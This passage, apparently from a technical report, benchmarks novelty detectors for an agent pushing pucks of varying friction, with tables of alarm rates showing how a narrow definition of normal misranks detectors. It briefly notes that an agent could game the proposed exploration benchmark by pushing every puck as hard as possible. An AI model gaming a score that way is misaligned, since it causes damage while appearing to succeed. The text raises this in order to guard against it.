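| Smoother track: θ = 1, noise of 0.1 | 4.1 pushes | Yes | 0.10 | No |
| Slope of 0.5, θ = 0.8 | Never detected | No | 0.57 | No |
| θ jumps between 0.5 and 1.5 at every push | About 200 pushes | No | 0.76 | Yes |
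| Hidden mark moved to 4, θ from the family | Never detected | No | 2.06 | Yes |

The six tasks cover every combination of the two labels. The most harmful task, the one with the moved mark, is also undetectable from the slides, so better statistics would not help detect it.

The table shows how often each of three simple detectors raises an alarm. The first uses the camera image. The second was trained on a single puck with θ = 1 and raises an alarm if the average of the 20 slides is more than 0.29 units away from 1. The third is designed for the whole family and raises an alarm if the average is below 0.24 or above 1.76. Each allows 1% false alarms on the cases its designer considered normal, which for the third means at most 1% for any puck in the family.

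| Test task | Should it raise an alarm? | Camera | Single-puck detector | Family detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pucks from the family | No | 1% | 43% | 0.1% |
| The same pucks, painted green | No | 100% | 43% | 0.1% |
| θ = 2 | Yes | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| θ = 1.6 | Yes | 1% | 100% | 8% |
| Smoother track | Yes | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Slope of 0.5, θ = 0.8 | Yes | 1% | 54% | 0% |
| θ jumps at every push | Yes | 1% | 3% | 0% |
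| Hidden mark moved to 4 | Yes | 1% | 43% | 0.1% |

A benchmark that used only the puck with θ = 1 as its normal case would rank the single-puck detector first. That detector would appear to catch half of the novel tasks on average, with 1% false alarms, while the family detector would catch only 18%. Testing on unseen pucks from the family reverses the ranking, because the single-puck detector raises false alarms for 43% of them, and for 97% of those with θ = 1.5.

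Several of its apparent successes also don't show that it detects new tasks. It goes off for 54% of pucks on the slope, but it goes off just as often for an ordinary puck with θ = 1.3, which has the same distribution of slides. Its 43% for the moved mark equals its false alarm rate. The puck with θ = 2 is the only task in the test that is both detectable and harmful, and the family detector does nearly as well on it with far fewer false alarms.

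The labels also show which of the family detector's misses to worry about. It rarely detects θ = 1.6, but 20 pushes provide little evidence and the agent copes well anyway. Its failure on the smoother track is a statistical weakness, because the detector uses only the average slide and so discards plentiful evidence. That miss does no harm here, but the same weakness could hide a dangerous change in the noise. The jumping puck is harmful, and detecting it requires either more practice pushes or stronger ones.

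Detection rates also depend on who chooses the actions, so the benchmark needs a second track in which agents choose their own. In this track, an agent that misses the slope because it never tried a backward push has failed to explore. The benchmark should penalize agents for any damage their experiments cause. Otherwise, an agent could score well by pushing every puck as hard as possible.

Another test separates detectors that flag tasks outside the training family from those that flag certain conditions regardless of the family. The designers train a second agent with θ fixed at 1 and the slope varying from 0 to 0.5, then give both agents the same two tasks.

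| Test task | First agent: θ varied, track level | Second agent: θ = 1, slope varied |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1.4, level track | In family | Out-of-family |
| θ = 1, slope of 0.4 | Out-of-family | In family |

With alternating pushes of force 1 and −1, both out-of-family cases provide 0.32 nats per push. A detector that measures novelty relative to training should raise an alarm for the slope with the first agent and for the slick puck with the second. If it raises an alarm for slopes with both agents, it has learned to treat slopes as unusual, but they are unusual only for the first agent.
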